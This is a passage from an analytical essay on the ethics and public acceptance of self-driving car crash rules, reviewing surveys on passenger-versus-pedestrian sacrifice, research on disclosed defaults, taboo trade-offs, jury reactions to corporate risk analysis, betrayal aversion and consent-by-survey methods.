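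In an invented example, a lower speed limit would add one minute to each of 10 million trips a year and prevent one death a year. A driver choosing a road compares a minute with a 1 in 10 million chance of being killed, and may well choose to save the minute. A citizen deciding on the speed limit compares one life a year with about 167,000 hours spread across everyone's trips. The facts are the same, but the life is much easier to notice in the citizen's comparison.

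Mouter and colleagues asked people both kinds of question. Their follow-up article, *The consumer-citizen duality*, summarises the result in its subtitle as "citizens prefer safety and drivers desire speed" and gives ten reasons for the difference. These experiments are a useful check on the surveys about crashes because they show a similar split in a choice that every driver has faced and that doesn't require anyone to imagine a certain death.

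People can value saving time more as citizens than as consumers. *Value of Time a citizen perspective* compared what people would pay from their own income to save time by taking another route with what they would have the government spend, from taxes it had already collected, to save them the same time. They put a higher value on the time the government saved. This was because they valued the time itself more when it came from public action, not because tax money felt easier to spend. So a person's values as a citizen can differ from their values as a consumer even when no one's safety is involved.

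### Imagining the passenger, the pedestrian or neither

Liu and Liu (2021), in *Selfish or Utilitarian Automated Vehicles?*, found little conflict between people's moral judgements and their preferences as buyers. The 580 participants saw more benefit in cars that protect their passengers, were more inclined to use them, and would pay a larger premium for them than for cars that minimise deaths. They gave the two kinds of car similar moral ratings, with no statistically significant difference.

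In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021) randomly assigned each participant to answer as the passenger, a pedestrian or an onlooker. The participants, who were in Germany, saw simple sketches of a road from above and had 15 seconds to say whether the car should sacrifice the passenger or the people on the road. One experiment used 325 people, mostly students, and a second repeated it with 365 older people from an online panel.

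People answering as the passenger were always the least willing to sacrifice the passenger, and those answering as a pedestrian were the most willing. The difference shrank in some comparisons as the number of pedestrians grew, but it never disappeared. A majority of those answering as the passenger were still prepared to die if the car could save two or more pedestrians. In two further experiments, Mayer and colleagues put up to ten passengers in the car against a single pedestrian. A majority of people answering as that pedestrian accepted that the car should hit them to save several passengers. This goes beyond what official guidance in Germany requires of pedestrians, since an ethics commission appointed by the transport ministry had said that people who do not create the risk must never be sacrificed for those who do.

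People may give such answers to appear nobler than they are. To check, Mayer and colleagues ran a fifth experiment in which 1,380 people imagined being a lone pedestrian in front of a car with five passengers. Of those asked directly, 41.0 per cent said that the car should kill the passengers to save their own life. The others answered in a way that hid their individual views. They read the statement about the car together with a second one, which in one version was "I was born in November or December", and reported only whether they agreed with exactly one of the statements, or with both or neither.

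Nobody can tell from such an answer what a particular person wants the car to do. But about 15.8 per cent of Germans have birthdays in those two months, so the researchers could work backwards from the totals. If a share *x* of people want the car to save them, then

share answering "both or neither" = 0.158*x* + 0.842(1 − *x*)

If *x* is 40 per cent, for example, about 57 per cent of people should answer "both or neither". The estimate from the hidden answers was 40.1 per cent, almost the same as the figure from the direct question. The same technique has revealed that people exaggerate how well they wash their hands, so it can detect this kind of politeness where it exists. The selfless majority therefore seems to have answered sincerely. But Bonnefon's respondents also gave selfless answers when asked what the car *should* do. Their answers changed when they were asked about the price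 of their own car, which Mayer and colleagues didn't ask about.

A Czech survey, Zackova and Romportl's *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018), compared the rider and the voter more directly. It asked some people to imagine sitting in the car and others to imagine voting in a plebiscite on how all such cars should behave. Of the riders, 73.3 per cent let the car kill a stranger outside to save themselves, while 79.7 per cent of the voters protected the person in the car. The voters were therefore more willing than the riders to sacrifice the person outside, but with about 180 people in each group, the difference could easily be chance. The respondents were young, with a median age of 25, and many came through a university mailing list, so the results are weak evidence about Czechs in general. Still, the survey shows that asking a question in the third person does not always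 produce a more generous answer.

These results also fit the 23 per cent approval that Bonnefon and colleagues found when only one pedestrian would be saved. By contrast, most of Mayer's participants preferred to sacrifice the passenger when the choice was one life against one. The only exception was in one experiment, where older panel members answering as passengers disagreed. It isn't clear whether the difference between the studies comes from the country, the drawings or the wording.

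Martin and colleagues think the entire conflict between what people consider right and what they would buy comes from showing them only the passenger's side of the crash. They gave 300 people an imaginary £50,000 to divide between a car that would swerve to save ten pedestrians and a car that would stay on course to save its passenger. One group read that they were the passenger, and another read that they could be either the passenger or one of the pedestrians. When the scenario was about the participants themselves, the first group gave £10,040 less to the car that would swerve than to the protective one, while the second gave it about £30,000 more. In a repeat with another 300 people, the first group gave the swerving car £5,973 less and the second gave it £28,360 more. In a third experiment, people rated how willing they were to buy and ride in each car, and the preference reversed in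 the same way, even when a family member was riding along.

This experiment shows that question order alone does not explain the gap between moral judgement and purchase in the original surveys. People who always answer the moral question first may feel that they have done their duty and are free to be selfish about the purchase. But Martin and colleagues put the questions in random order, and participants who saw only the passenger's side still judged the death-minimising car more moral while spending more on the protective one.

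The reversal is less convincing as an account of buying. It depends on people imagining that the car they are paying for may run them over, which hardly ever happens to a real owner, who faces Ana's choice. Someone who could be either inside the car or in front of it is like a person voting on a rule for all cars, and the experiment is good evidence that such a person would choose to minimise deaths. Martin and colleagues advise carmakers to include both perspectives in their advertising. Carmakers would have to word such an advertisement carefully, because a customer might wrongly conclude that buying the death-minimising car makes its owner safer when crossing the road.

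### Options that the surveys left out

Most of these surveys asked people to choose who would die in a crash. The largest, the Moral Machine, was a website where millions of people compared pairs of unavoidable accidents and chose the more acceptable one. The victims differed in traits such as age, sex, fitness and social status. The designers concluded that people preferred to save more lives rather than fewer and the young rather than the old, with weaker preferences for saving women and the fit.

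Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that the format had created some of these preferences. They recruited samples that roughly matched the populations of the United States and Britain. Half of the participants had to choose which group a car should save, and 87.7 per cent of them saved women over men. The other half could also choose to treat both groups equally, and 97.9 per cent did.

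Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, defended the Moral Machine by criticising the wording of Bigman and Gray's survey. Two of the options contained the word "kill", but the third did not. They argued that a car that treats children and old people equally could just as truthfully be described as killing them indiscriminately, and that fewer people would choose that option. Bigman and Gray had also tried a blunter version, in which the car decides "who to save and who to kill" without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, though 92.6 per cent still wanted the car to ignore gender.

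The two teams agree about whether cars should favour passengers or pedestrians, the conflict that matters most for buyers. In Bigman and Gray's survey, equal treatment was the most common answer to this question and to every other except whether to save more people or fewer. Awad and colleagues had let Moral Machine users adjust a slider for each preference after they finished the game. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the most common position between passengers and pedestrians was the exact middle. The teams still disagree about age, since these users continued to favour the young.

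People tend to count a passenger's life and a pedestrian's life equally when given that option. But a car that counts every life equally and saves the larger number will kill its one passenger to spare ten pedestrians, so it isn't a compromise between the protective car and the self-sacrificing one, though it sounds like one. Anyone who chooses both "treat equally" and "save more" has chosen the car that minimises deaths, perhaps without noticing that they would be its passenger.

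A different kind of compromise did very well in a survey in China. Sui (2023), in *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas*, asked 460 people about four cars. For each car, they said whether they would build it if they were the designer and whether they would buy it.

| Crash rule | Would design it | Would buy it |
|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice the few to save the many | 55.7% | 44.1% |
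| Make the highest risk of death as low as possible | 58.3% | 55.7% |
| Protect the owner | 39.1% | 41.5% |
| Protect the owner, but save the larger number when only pedestrians are at risk | 83.9% | 77.4% |

Sui calls the last rule a hybrid of the first and third and describes it as a balance between self-sacrifice and reducing harm. But whenever the owner's life is at stake, the hybrid car does what the third car does and runs over the five pedestrians. More than twice as many people were willing to design the hybrid as the third car, which suggests they were reacting to something other than what would happen to those five. The hybrid may have sounded more reasonable, since the survey described the third rule as directly sacrificing pedestrians. All respondents also saw the four rules in the same order, with the hybrid last, after three rules that each had an obvious drawback. Or people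 may really think better of a car that puts its owner first if it behaves well when its owner is not at risk.

Sui's table shows a modest gap between designing and buying, though Sui calls it large. The gap is 11.5 percentage points for the rule that could kill the owner and less than 7 for the others. Sui bases the claim on a statistical test of how closely people's two answers were related, which showed that most people gave the same answer both times.

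Some respondents want none of the rules on offer. When asked which car they would buy, forty-five of Sui's participants wrote their own answer. Eleven said the car should avoid the dilemma by driving more slowly or breaking down less often, and another eleven wanted a solution without any sacrifice. A survey described in *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* found that people preferred a car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop, whether or not this led to the best result. This rule is simple, and other road users can predict what a car following it will do. But when a survey offers only "swerve" and "stay", it is hard to tell whether people who choose "stay" prefer this rule or want to protect the passenger.

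### Small risks instead of certain deaths

Few cars will ever have to choose between killing one person and killing ten. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* used dilemmas whose outcomes were certain, and acknowledges that these are exaggerated. It recommends studying ordinary conflicts instead, such as how boldly a car should overtake. This could matter a good deal, because a passenger may accept a slightly higher risk for other people's sake but still refuse certain death. In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021) had people program a car to save either five pedestrians or its driver. Most saved the pedestrians, but their choices depended on the risk of injury they perceived.

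Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, studied the situation closest to everyday driving. They surveyed 1,807 people, chosen to match Germany's population by age, sex and region. Participants saw a picture of a driverless car travelling between two other vehicles and could slide the car left or right in 99 steps. Moving it closer to one vehicle made a collision with that vehicle more likely. A collision was very unlikely in any position, but it would kill everyone in both vehicles. The total risk of a collision was lowest in the middle.

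On average, people moved the car away from the vehicle with more people inside, by about two steps for each extra person. If they had cared only about avoiding collisions, they would have left it in the middle. In some versions the driverless car was empty, and in others the participants imagined riding in it. The riders also moved it, by about 1.6 steps for each extra person, although every step away from the middle made their own death more likely. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

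To check whether the riders had understood that they were putting themselves in danger, Krügel and Uhl invited about a hundred of the participants back and asked them where a collision was least likely. 92 per cent correctly said the middle. The team concluded that people knowingly accept some risk for others, and that the social dilemma may be weaker in ordinary traffic than in the stark cases.

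The first conclusion is well supported, within limits. With five people in one vehicle and one in the other, the riders' average works out to about six steps out of 99. They gave up very little safety, because the risk rose slowly near the middle and steeply towards the edges. The simulations by Tolksdorf and colleagues suggested that even small concessions can be worth having.

The conclusion about the social dilemma goes too far. Krügel and Uhl asked where the car *should* drive. When Bonnefon and colleagues asked what a car should do, people who imagined sitting in it also gave generous answers, and the selfishness appeared only when they thought about buying. Nobody in the German survey had to choose between a car that edges away from the fuller vehicle and one that stays in the middle. To find out whether people would pay for the generous car, researchers would have to offer both for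 sale, even if only hypothetically. Krügel and Uhl themselves suggest an experiment in which participants lose real money whenever their own car has a collision.

They also suggest a reason to ask people in advance. A driver in an emergency thinks of their own safety, but the same person can think calmly beforehand about what distances are fair, and a driverless car can then hold them to the answer. On this view, a popular vote on how cars should share out risk would have a moral authority that behaviour at the wheel lacks. The argument is attractive, but time to think removes only the panic from people's answers. The buyers in the 2015 surveys were calm, sitting at a computer, and self-interest still led them to prefer the protective model for themselves.

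### Riding in a car whose rule nobody has explained

Driverless cars now carry passengers in some American cities, as *Goodness behind a wheel* notes, so researchers can study real bookings as well as imaginary purchases. Someone who books a robotaxi may be accepting only the fare and the general safety of the service. The booking is evidence about a crash rule only if the passenger knows the rule.

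There is little public evidence of how companies program these trade-offs. Krügel and Uhl describe patents by Google and its sister company Waymo in which a car adds up the risks of each possible action, including the risks to pedestrians. The patents don't specify how large each harm is or who decides this. Another Google patent describes a car that moves away from a lorry on one side even though this brings it closer to a small car on the other, and mentions that the car might instead leave more room for vulnerable road users. Companies never use many of the things they patent, and hardly any passengers read patents. According to *All things equal*, a study based on interviews with experts, Mercedes-Benz was more explicit and announced that it would put the safety of occupants ahead of that of other road users. Sui reports that this drew heavy criticism.

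A robotaxi also changes the choice that the surveys described, because the passenger doesn't own the car and can't pick its settings. If the whole fleet follows one rule, a passenger may be crossing the road in front of another of the company's cars minutes later. That is much closer to Martin and colleagues' scenario than buying a family car is, and closer to living under a law. If a rival company offered a fleet that put its passengers first, people would again be tempted to take the protective car and leave the sacrifice to others.

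Opinion surveys suggest that people have bigger worries about self-driving cars than the crash rule. Liu and Liu found little intention to use either the selfish or the death-minimising car, and considered this a more urgent problem than the rare dilemmas. Krügel and Uhl's participants rated how much they looked forward to a future with self-driving cars at an average of 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI* (2026) reviews research showing that people want a driverless car to be much safer than a human driver before they find it acceptable. Telling them that it is safer than the average driver is not enough, because most people believe they drive better than average. The same review criticises researchers for repeatedly asking how dangerous the machines seem but rarely asking how dangerous nearby human drivers seem.

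People may turn down a driverless car because they object to the technology, and those who ride in one every day may never have thought about whom it would protect in a crash. Growing ridership would show that general distrust of the technology is fading. To learn whether passengers accept a crash rule, a company would have to state it on the booking screen, next to a similar service with a different rule, and see which car people choose.

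## How being told changes what people accept

When a company tells passengers about an ethical trade-off to find out whether they accept it, the notice itself could change their answer. Suppose a robotaxi company says on its booking screen that its software counts passengers' risk three times as heavily as a pedestrian's. Passengers learn that the car will sometimes pass closer to people on foot. They may also come to see the company as frank for admitting this, or callous for planning it. The company could describe the same software as "we put our passengers first" or "we let pedestrians bear more of the risk", and each wording directs attention to a different effect.

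A disclosure can affect passengers through the fact it states, its wording, or the impression it gives of the company, but only the fact concerns the trade-off itself. If passengers refuse the ride because they have come to dislike the company or because a phrase put them off, their refusal is poor evidence of what they think of the rule. The same is true if they accept because the company sounded honest.

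### Defaults that people know about

Some of the best evidence on these effects concerns defaults, not crashes. A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. Most people keep the default, and critics suspected that this depended on people not noticing. The philosopher Luc Bovens wrote that such techniques "typically work best in the dark".

In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) tested this on university alumni and newspaper readers, whose average age was about 50. Participants filled in a hypothetical advance directive, a document stating which treatments a person wants if they become too ill to say. The form came with answers already ticked for five treatments, including dialysis and a feeding tube. On some forms these answers favoured prolonging life, and on others they favoured comfort. The researchers told half of the participants about the ticked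 answers before they started and the other half only after they finished. Everyone then filled in a second form with nothing ticked.

| Share choosing comfort, average of five treatments | Form favoured comfort | Form favoured prolonging life | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First form, not warned | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| First form, warned | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| Second form, told after the first | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |

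Loewenstein and colleagues stress that the default's effect survived the warning, but it also shrank by about two-fifths. The warning explained that other people had received the opposite form, so nobody had reason to read the ticks as a recommendation. A carmaker's factory setting would look much more like a recommendation. The form did not change answers to a broader question about the goal of care, on which more than three-quarters of each group chose comfort. Defaults seem to have moved these participants only where their views were less settled, and few people have settled views on crash rules.

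Steffel, Williams and Pogacar (2016), in *Ethically Deployed Defaults*, went further and told people how the default was meant to influence their choices. In one experiment, they gave away hot chocolate at a university. Everybody took whipped cream when a sign said it was included unless they asked otherwise, compared with 6 per cent when the default was no cream. When a second sign explained the purpose of the default, the figures were 90 and 2 per cent. Across four larger experiments, the default shifted choices by 1.29 standard deviations with disclosure and 1.16 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

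Disclosure did change what people thought of whoever had set the default. In one of these experiments, 779 people imagined renting a flat with up to 14 optional upgrades, which the landlord either included unless they declined or left out unless they asked. Telling them how the arrangement would influence them raised its fairness rating slightly, from 5.25 to 5.58 out of 7. It also led them to choose fewer luxury upgrades, 4.88 on average instead of 6.12, whether or not these were the default. The number of energy-saving upgrades hardly changed. So people adjusted for who stood to gain, but did not correct for the default's influence on their choices.

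Participants had little or nothing to lose in most of these choices. In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018) gave 214 students in Rotterdam €10 each to keep or donate to a fund that retires carbon emission licences. Some students saw a blank box, and others saw a button suggesting €8, with or without an explanation.

| What the students saw | Average gift | Gave exactly €8 |
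|---|---|---|
| Blank box | €1.67 | 0% |
| €8 button | €3.24 | 20% |
| Button, with a warning that it might influence them | €2.49 | 7% |
| Button, with its purpose of encouraging higher gifts | €2.92 | 15% |
| Button, with both explanations | €2.85 | 17% |

The differences among the four groups with a button were not statistically significant, and the explanations did not make students angrier or more likely to feel that their freedom was threatened. Bruns and colleagues conclude that a default can be transparent and still work. But with only about 40 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real drop in the default's effect. The warning alone removed about half of the extra money the button raised, while the groups that also learned the purpose kept most of it. If that pattern is real, people become suspicious when they learn that someone is steering them, but less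 so when they also learn why. Paunov, Vogel and colleagues, in *Transparent by choice*, found that people complied more with online defaults when the organisation volunteered an explanation.

People may keep a default after being told about it without having accepted it. David Hagmann, one of Loewenstein's co-authors, said in a Carnegie Mellon University press release that nudges don't depend on deception and so raise no ethical concerns, provided that the default is the best option for the individual. Steffel and colleagues, however, think people keep a disclosed default because it still leads them to look first for reasons in its favour, and knowing this doesn't tell them how to stop. When the researchers made participants say which of the two options they preferred and why, the default's influence fell. So a driver who leaves a disclosed factory setting alone may not have made an informed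 decision to accept the trade-off, and a company that wanted to find out would have to make the driver choose.

### Lives against money

People react much less calmly to some other trade-offs. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) call a trade-off taboo if it sets something a community treats as beyond price, such as a life, against something ordinary, such as money. They call it tragic if both things are beyond price, as when one life is set against another.

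In one experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital manager. In the taboo version, he could spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant to save Johnny, aged five, or on better equipment and salaries to attract good doctors. In the tragic version, he had one liver and had to choose which of two dying boys would get it. Some participants read that Robert found the decision easy and made it quickly, while others read that he made it only after long thought. The researchers measured participants' outrage on a scale from 1 to 7.

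| What Robert did | Decided quickly | Decided after long thought |
|---|---|---|
| Saved Johnny instead of keeping the money | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Kept the money for the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Saved Johnny instead of the other boy | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| Saved the other boy instead of Johnny | 4.31 | 3.33 |

People thought better of Robert for deliberating carefully when he had to choose between two boys, but worse of him for it when the choice was between a boy and money, even if he saved the boy. Tetlock and colleagues explain that people see comparing a child with money as a betrayal of the child, much as they would think less of a parent who had worked out a price for their child.

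A crash rule that divides risk between passengers and pedestrians is closer to a tragic trade-off, so a carmaker might gain by showing how long it struggled with the decision. But it would be unwise to publicise a long debate over whether a better pedestrian sensor was worth $200.

Whether a trade-off seems taboo or tragic depends partly on what the description leaves out. Robert's equipment and doctors would presumably have saved other patients, whom the scenario never mentions. If it had named one of them, the taboo trade-off would have looked tragic. According to Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone redescribes it as tragic or routine. It is reasonable for them to change their minds if the new description adds a relevant fact, such as the existence of the other patients. If it only adds kinder wording, their later approval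 is no better as evidence than their earlier outrage.

What people consider taboo also varies with their politics. In another of the experiments, students from campus political groups judged the sale of votes, body organs and adoption rights. Liberals, conservatives and socialists were outraged, but the libertarians, of whom there were only 12, were barely annoyed.

### Jurors who punish the calculation

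Every safety feature costs money, so carmakers can't avoid weighing lives against cost. When American juries have learned that a company did this, they have sometimes reacted much as Tetlock's participants reacted to Robert. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a company and are added to the compensation for victims. *Corporate Risk Analysis* (Viscusi, 2000) explains that this was partly because the company had compared the risk of burns with the cost of changing the design.

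Another of Viscusi's cases concerns Sergio Jimenez, a six-year-old who died when the rear door of his family's Chrysler minivan opened in a crash. Chrysler had considered a new latch, which would have cost $100,000 for tooling and 50 cents per van, but decided that the old one posed no significant risk. The jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages. Viscusi thinks jurors in such cases compare the 50 cents with the child's death, when they should compare the cost of changing every van with the number of deaths the change would prevent.

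But the right comparison doesn't always favour the company. Suppose Chrysler had built a million of these vans, so the change would have cost $600,000 in total. In 2015, American transport regulators valued preventing one death at $9.1 million. Such figures come from what people pay to avoid small risks. For example, if 100,000 people would each pay $91 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $9.1 million to prevent one expected death. At that value, the new latch would have been worth fitting if it had at least a 7 per cent chance of saving one life.

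To find out whether a risk analysis itself provokes jurors, Viscusi gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service different versions of a car accident case. They awarded punitive damages more often when the company had carried out a risk analysis than when it hadn't. Even a sound analysis, of the kind government agencies use, did not protect the company. When the company had put a higher value on life, the mock jurors imposed a larger penalty, apparently because they took that value as a starting point for the award.

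MacCoun was not surprised by this result, given the earlier scandal over the Ford Pinto (*The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*). The public had learned that Ford used a cost-benefit analysis to reject an $11 safety change to each car. People who remember that case may reasonably suspect any company that produces such an analysis. But suspicion that companies undervalue life can't explain why jurors fined a company more when it placed a higher value on life. A later pair of experiments in *Punitive Damages* (Viscusi, 2002) also found that the size of the award depended on how the analysis was presented at trial.

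Juries reward ignorance if they treat a company that never examined its door latches more leniently than one that examined them and made a defensible choice. One defence of the jurors is that knowing about a danger and doing nothing is worse than never knowing. This is often true of individuals, and it is why Lin thought that a programmer might look like a premeditated killer. But when a company has never examined its latches, it has usually decided not to look.

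### The airbag that might kill

People can also reject a safer product because of the way it might fail them. *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* (Aimone, Ball and King-Casas, 2015) describes a 2003 experiment in which Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff asked people to choose between two cars that differed only in their airbags. With the first airbag, the driver had a 2 per cent risk of dying in a serious accident. The second lowered that risk to 1 per cent but added a 0.01 per cent risk that the force of the airbag would kill someone who would otherwise have lived.

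In 10,000 serious accidents, 200 people would die with the first airbag and 101 with the second, including one killed by the airbag itself. Yet many people preferred the first. In a later study by the same researchers, most participants avoided the safer one, according to ABA Journal's *'Betrayal Effect' Leads Consumers to Reject Safer Products, Law Prof Finds*. Koehler and Gershoff call this betrayal aversion, a special dislike of being harmed by something meant to protect you.

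Suppose a self-driving car is programmed to swerve into a wall, killing its passenger, when that would spare three pedestrians. A buyer might be much safer in this car than in an ordinary one, and still refuse it after reading a single sentence disclosing what it would do. Ordinary cars come with no such disclosure, although their drivers may die in many more ways.

Koehler and Gershoff (2005), in *Betrayal aversion is reasonable*, deny that such choices are simply mistakes, and their view has some merit. If people punish betrayal heavily, those they rely on have more reason to be trustworthy. Aimone and Houser (2011) found in laboratory games that players repaid each other's trust more often in groups that included betrayal-averse people. Manufacturers might likewise be more careful if buyers were known to refuse products that could betray them. But to have that influence, the buyer of the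 first airbag accepts an extra 1 in 100 chance of dying in a serious accident, which seems far too much.

The aversion also weakens under conditions that don't alter the risk. In five further studies in *Safety First?*, Koehler and Gershoff found that more people chose the safer product when they saw the risks in a picture, when the description included pleasant images, or when the product would fail to act instead of causing the harm itself. People also chose it more often for somebody else than for themselves. This last difference resembles the gap between citizens and buyers in the crash surveys, and suggests that fear of betrayal may explain part of that gap, since voters choose mostly for other people while buyers imagine their own car harming them.

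Not everyone feels this way, at least about money. Aimone and colleagues asked 56 students what chance of a good outcome they would need before risking $10, once when another person would decide the outcome and once when a lottery would. About 45 per cent required better odds when a person would decide, but 32 per cent required better odds with the lottery. A single figure for the public's reaction to a disclosed crash rule could therefore hide groups that react in opposite ways.

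### Admitting the use of AI

Disclosure can also make people less trusted when no one's life is at stake. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 studies in which people who said they had used AI in their work lost some of their audience's trust. This happened whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Softening the disclosure, for example by saying that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had checked it, did not prevent the loss, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. The loss was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

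The loss of trust remained even when the audience already knew that AI was involved. This suggests that disclosure does more than supply a fact, and that people also draw conclusions about the person who discloses. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (Schilke and Reimann, 2026) describes these conclusions. If a manager tells her team that she used ChatGPT to shortlist job candidates, the team may have concerns that aren't about the candidates she picked. They may think that people don't normally hire this way, that she isn't putting in the effort, and that the shortlist doesn't reflect her own judgement.

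In experiments with labels on news articles, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that detailed accounts of how journalists had used AI lowered readers' trust, but that not every disclosure did. About two-thirds of participants still preferred the detailed version. Most of those who preferred a single line wanted the option to open a fuller explanation.

Those readers may have been consistent, since someone can want to know about a fault in a house and think less of the house afterwards. If AI makes an article less reliable, trust ought to fall, and a label that kept trust high would serve the reader badly. In their later article, Schilke and Reimann describe the worrying case, where the quality of the work is the same but the honest person is penalised for saying how they did it. They warn that this encourages concealment.

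This research is about trust in people who use AI, which is different from acceptance of a rule built into the AI. But it suggests that a company should expect to lose some trust if it explains how its chatbot decides which conversations to report, even if the rule is a good one. That loss might fade as AI becomes more familiar. Schilke and Reimann leave this question open in *Being honest about using AI can backfire on your credibility*, their own account of the research for PsyPost.

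### Told first or finding out later

A company deciding whether to disclose a trade-off has to compare how people would react to being told with how they would react to finding out. Steffel and colleagues tested the timing of disclosure by asking 817 people to imagine a landlord who wanted tenants to choose energy-saving upgrades, either to help the environment or to get a tax break. He always gave his motive at the start, but explained how the form would steer tenants either before or after they chose.

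| Willingness to deal with the landlord again, out of 7 | Explained before | Explained after |
|---|---|---|
| He wants to help the environment | 5.29 | 4.20 |
| He wants a tax break | 4.14 | 3.71 |

Tenants chose about the same number of upgrades whether the landlord explained early or late, but if he explained late, they thought him less ethical and were less willing to deal with him again. Explaining late lowered their opinion of the well-meaning landlord more than twice as much as their opinion of the self-interested one. They then thought about as well of him as they did of a self-interested landlord who was open from the start. A carmaker with a generous rule may therefore have more to lose by hiding it than one with a selfish rule.

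Both landlords at least admitted what they had done. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell furthest when a third party exposed someone's use of AI. A newspaper report that a car had been favouring its passengers for years would be this kind of exposure. A late, half-hidden admission might not be received much better. Al-Sibai, for example, called OpenAI's statement on police referrals "buried".

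These results suggest that honesty is prudent, but they don't account for the chance that a company keeps quiet and is never exposed. Suppose a carmaker would lose 8 per cent of its sales by announcing its rule, and 30 per cent if a journalist exposed it. Announcing loses fewer sales on average only if the chance of exposure is above 8 in 30, or about 27 per cent. A company that puts the chance at 10 per cent expects to lose only 3 per cent of its sales by keeping quiet, so it will be tempted to do so even though it knows exposure is the worst outcome.

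### What an angry reaction proves

Mercedes-Benz drew criticism in 2016 for saying that it would put occupants first, and then issued a correction. One objection, Sui reports, was that this put passengers above more vulnerable road users, such as children.

A useful way to judge such a reaction is to ask whether the same complaint would apply to a company that had the same rule and said nothing. The complaint about children would, because a child at the roadside faces the same danger whether or not the carmaker has talked to the press, and never agreed to take the risk. Under Luban's version of the publicity test, this kind of reaction counts against a rule because it rests on a good reason. Tenants who took fewer luxury upgrades when they learned what the landlord wanted also had a good reason.

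The mock jurors' reaction is weaker evidence against the trade-off itself. They were harsher on a company that had analysed a risk than on one that had not, so at least part of their complaint was about the analysis. The reaction of the buyers who rejected the safer airbag is harder to interpret. They objected to a real feature of the product, and would have objected to it if they had discovered it themselves, but they accepted almost twice the risk of death to avoid it. Their reaction shows that people care how they die as well as how likely they are to die, but it doesn't show that selling the safer airbag would be wrong.

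Even if the criticism of Mercedes-Benz was justified, a rival with the same rule and a more careful spokesman would have escaped it. A company can also withdraw a statement without changing its software, so a correction alone protects no one. Other carmakers could easily conclude that it is safer to say nothing about whom their cars protect.

Some companies may go further and avoid measuring risks at all. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, blames this for the failures behind General Motors' 2014 recall of cars with faulty ignition switches. He argues that courts had been so hostile to risk analyses that the company stopped thinking about safety systematically. It is difficult to prove why a company failed to do something, and General Motors may have had other reasons. But the incentive is real, and it is worse than an incentive to keep secrets, because a company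 that has never measured a risk can't reduce it or disclose it.

Viscusi proposes that courts protect companies that analyse risks responsibly and use the government's value for a life. Without these conditions, courts would also protect poor analyses, such as the car industry's earlier ones. According to *Pricing lives for corporate and governmental risk decisions*, carmakers had based the value of a life on court awards for wrongful deaths, which Viscusi considers far too low. A company that values a life at $500,000 will reject a $600,000 latch even when it expects the latch to save one person.

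A regulator could require all carmakers to publish their crash rules before sale. Compulsory disclosure might still lower trust in the whole industry, as Schilke and Reimann's results suggest, but no company would lose customers to a rival that disclosed nothing. The regulator would also have to set the wording, because each company would otherwise describe only the half of the trade-off that made it look good. If the notice listed expected injuries to passengers and to pedestrians together, with the figures for an ordinary car, buyers would be less likely to focus on the risk of being driven into a wall and overlook the other risks to their lives.

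## Asking a sample in advance: does it predict how people react?

A company can test a disclosure on a few hundred people before deciding what to tell everyone else. Researchers who experiment on people have discussed this method for half a century, because they often can't tell participants the truth without ruining the experiment. A psychologist who wants to know whether strangers will help a man having a heart attack can't tell them he is an actor. Codes of research ethics say that participants must know a study's purpose, but Soble (1978), in *Deception in Social Science Research*, pointed out that some knowledge cannot "for logical reasons alone" be obtained without deception.

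### Asking people like the participants

In 1973 the psychologist Ellen Berscheid and her colleagues proposed a survey method in an article called *Anticipating Informed Consent*. Researchers would describe the whole experiment, including the deception, to people from the same population as the participants, and ask whether they would take part. A high rate of refusal would warn the researchers before they had deceived anyone. Norman Fost, a paediatrician, suggested a similar system for medicine in 1975 and called the people consulted surrogates. Others have used the term presumptive consent for approval from such a survey. Even if a surrogate's answer matches what a participant would say, it is not the participant's consent.

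Wilson (2014), in *Counterfactual Consent and the Use of Deception in Research*, calls a deception "counterfactual-defeating" if the person would have refused to take part had they known what the researchers were hiding, and "counterfactual-compatible" if they would have agreed anyway. Suppose a woman will volunteer only for cancer research, and researchers who know this tell her falsely that their study is about cancer. She would clearly have refused had she known the truth, so no survey is needed. In less obvious cases, Wilson suggests describing the plan fully to a sample of people and asking whether they would take part. If most would, the deception is probably counterfactual-compatible for most participants, though any one of them may be an exception.

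Clarke, in *Justifying Deception in Social Science Research*, sees a serious problem with asking randomly chosen "peer consultants". They can say what a typical member of their group would accept, but the people most likely to suffer are often untypical. Soble's solution was for volunteers to agree in general to being deceived and then name a friend or relative, who would hear the full plan and could refuse for them. Clarke describes a similar arrangement in which "Aunt Mabel", a trusted relative, learns about the deception and advises her nephew whether to take part. This could work for a laboratory with forty volunteers, but a carmaker with 200,000 buyers would have to rely on a sample.

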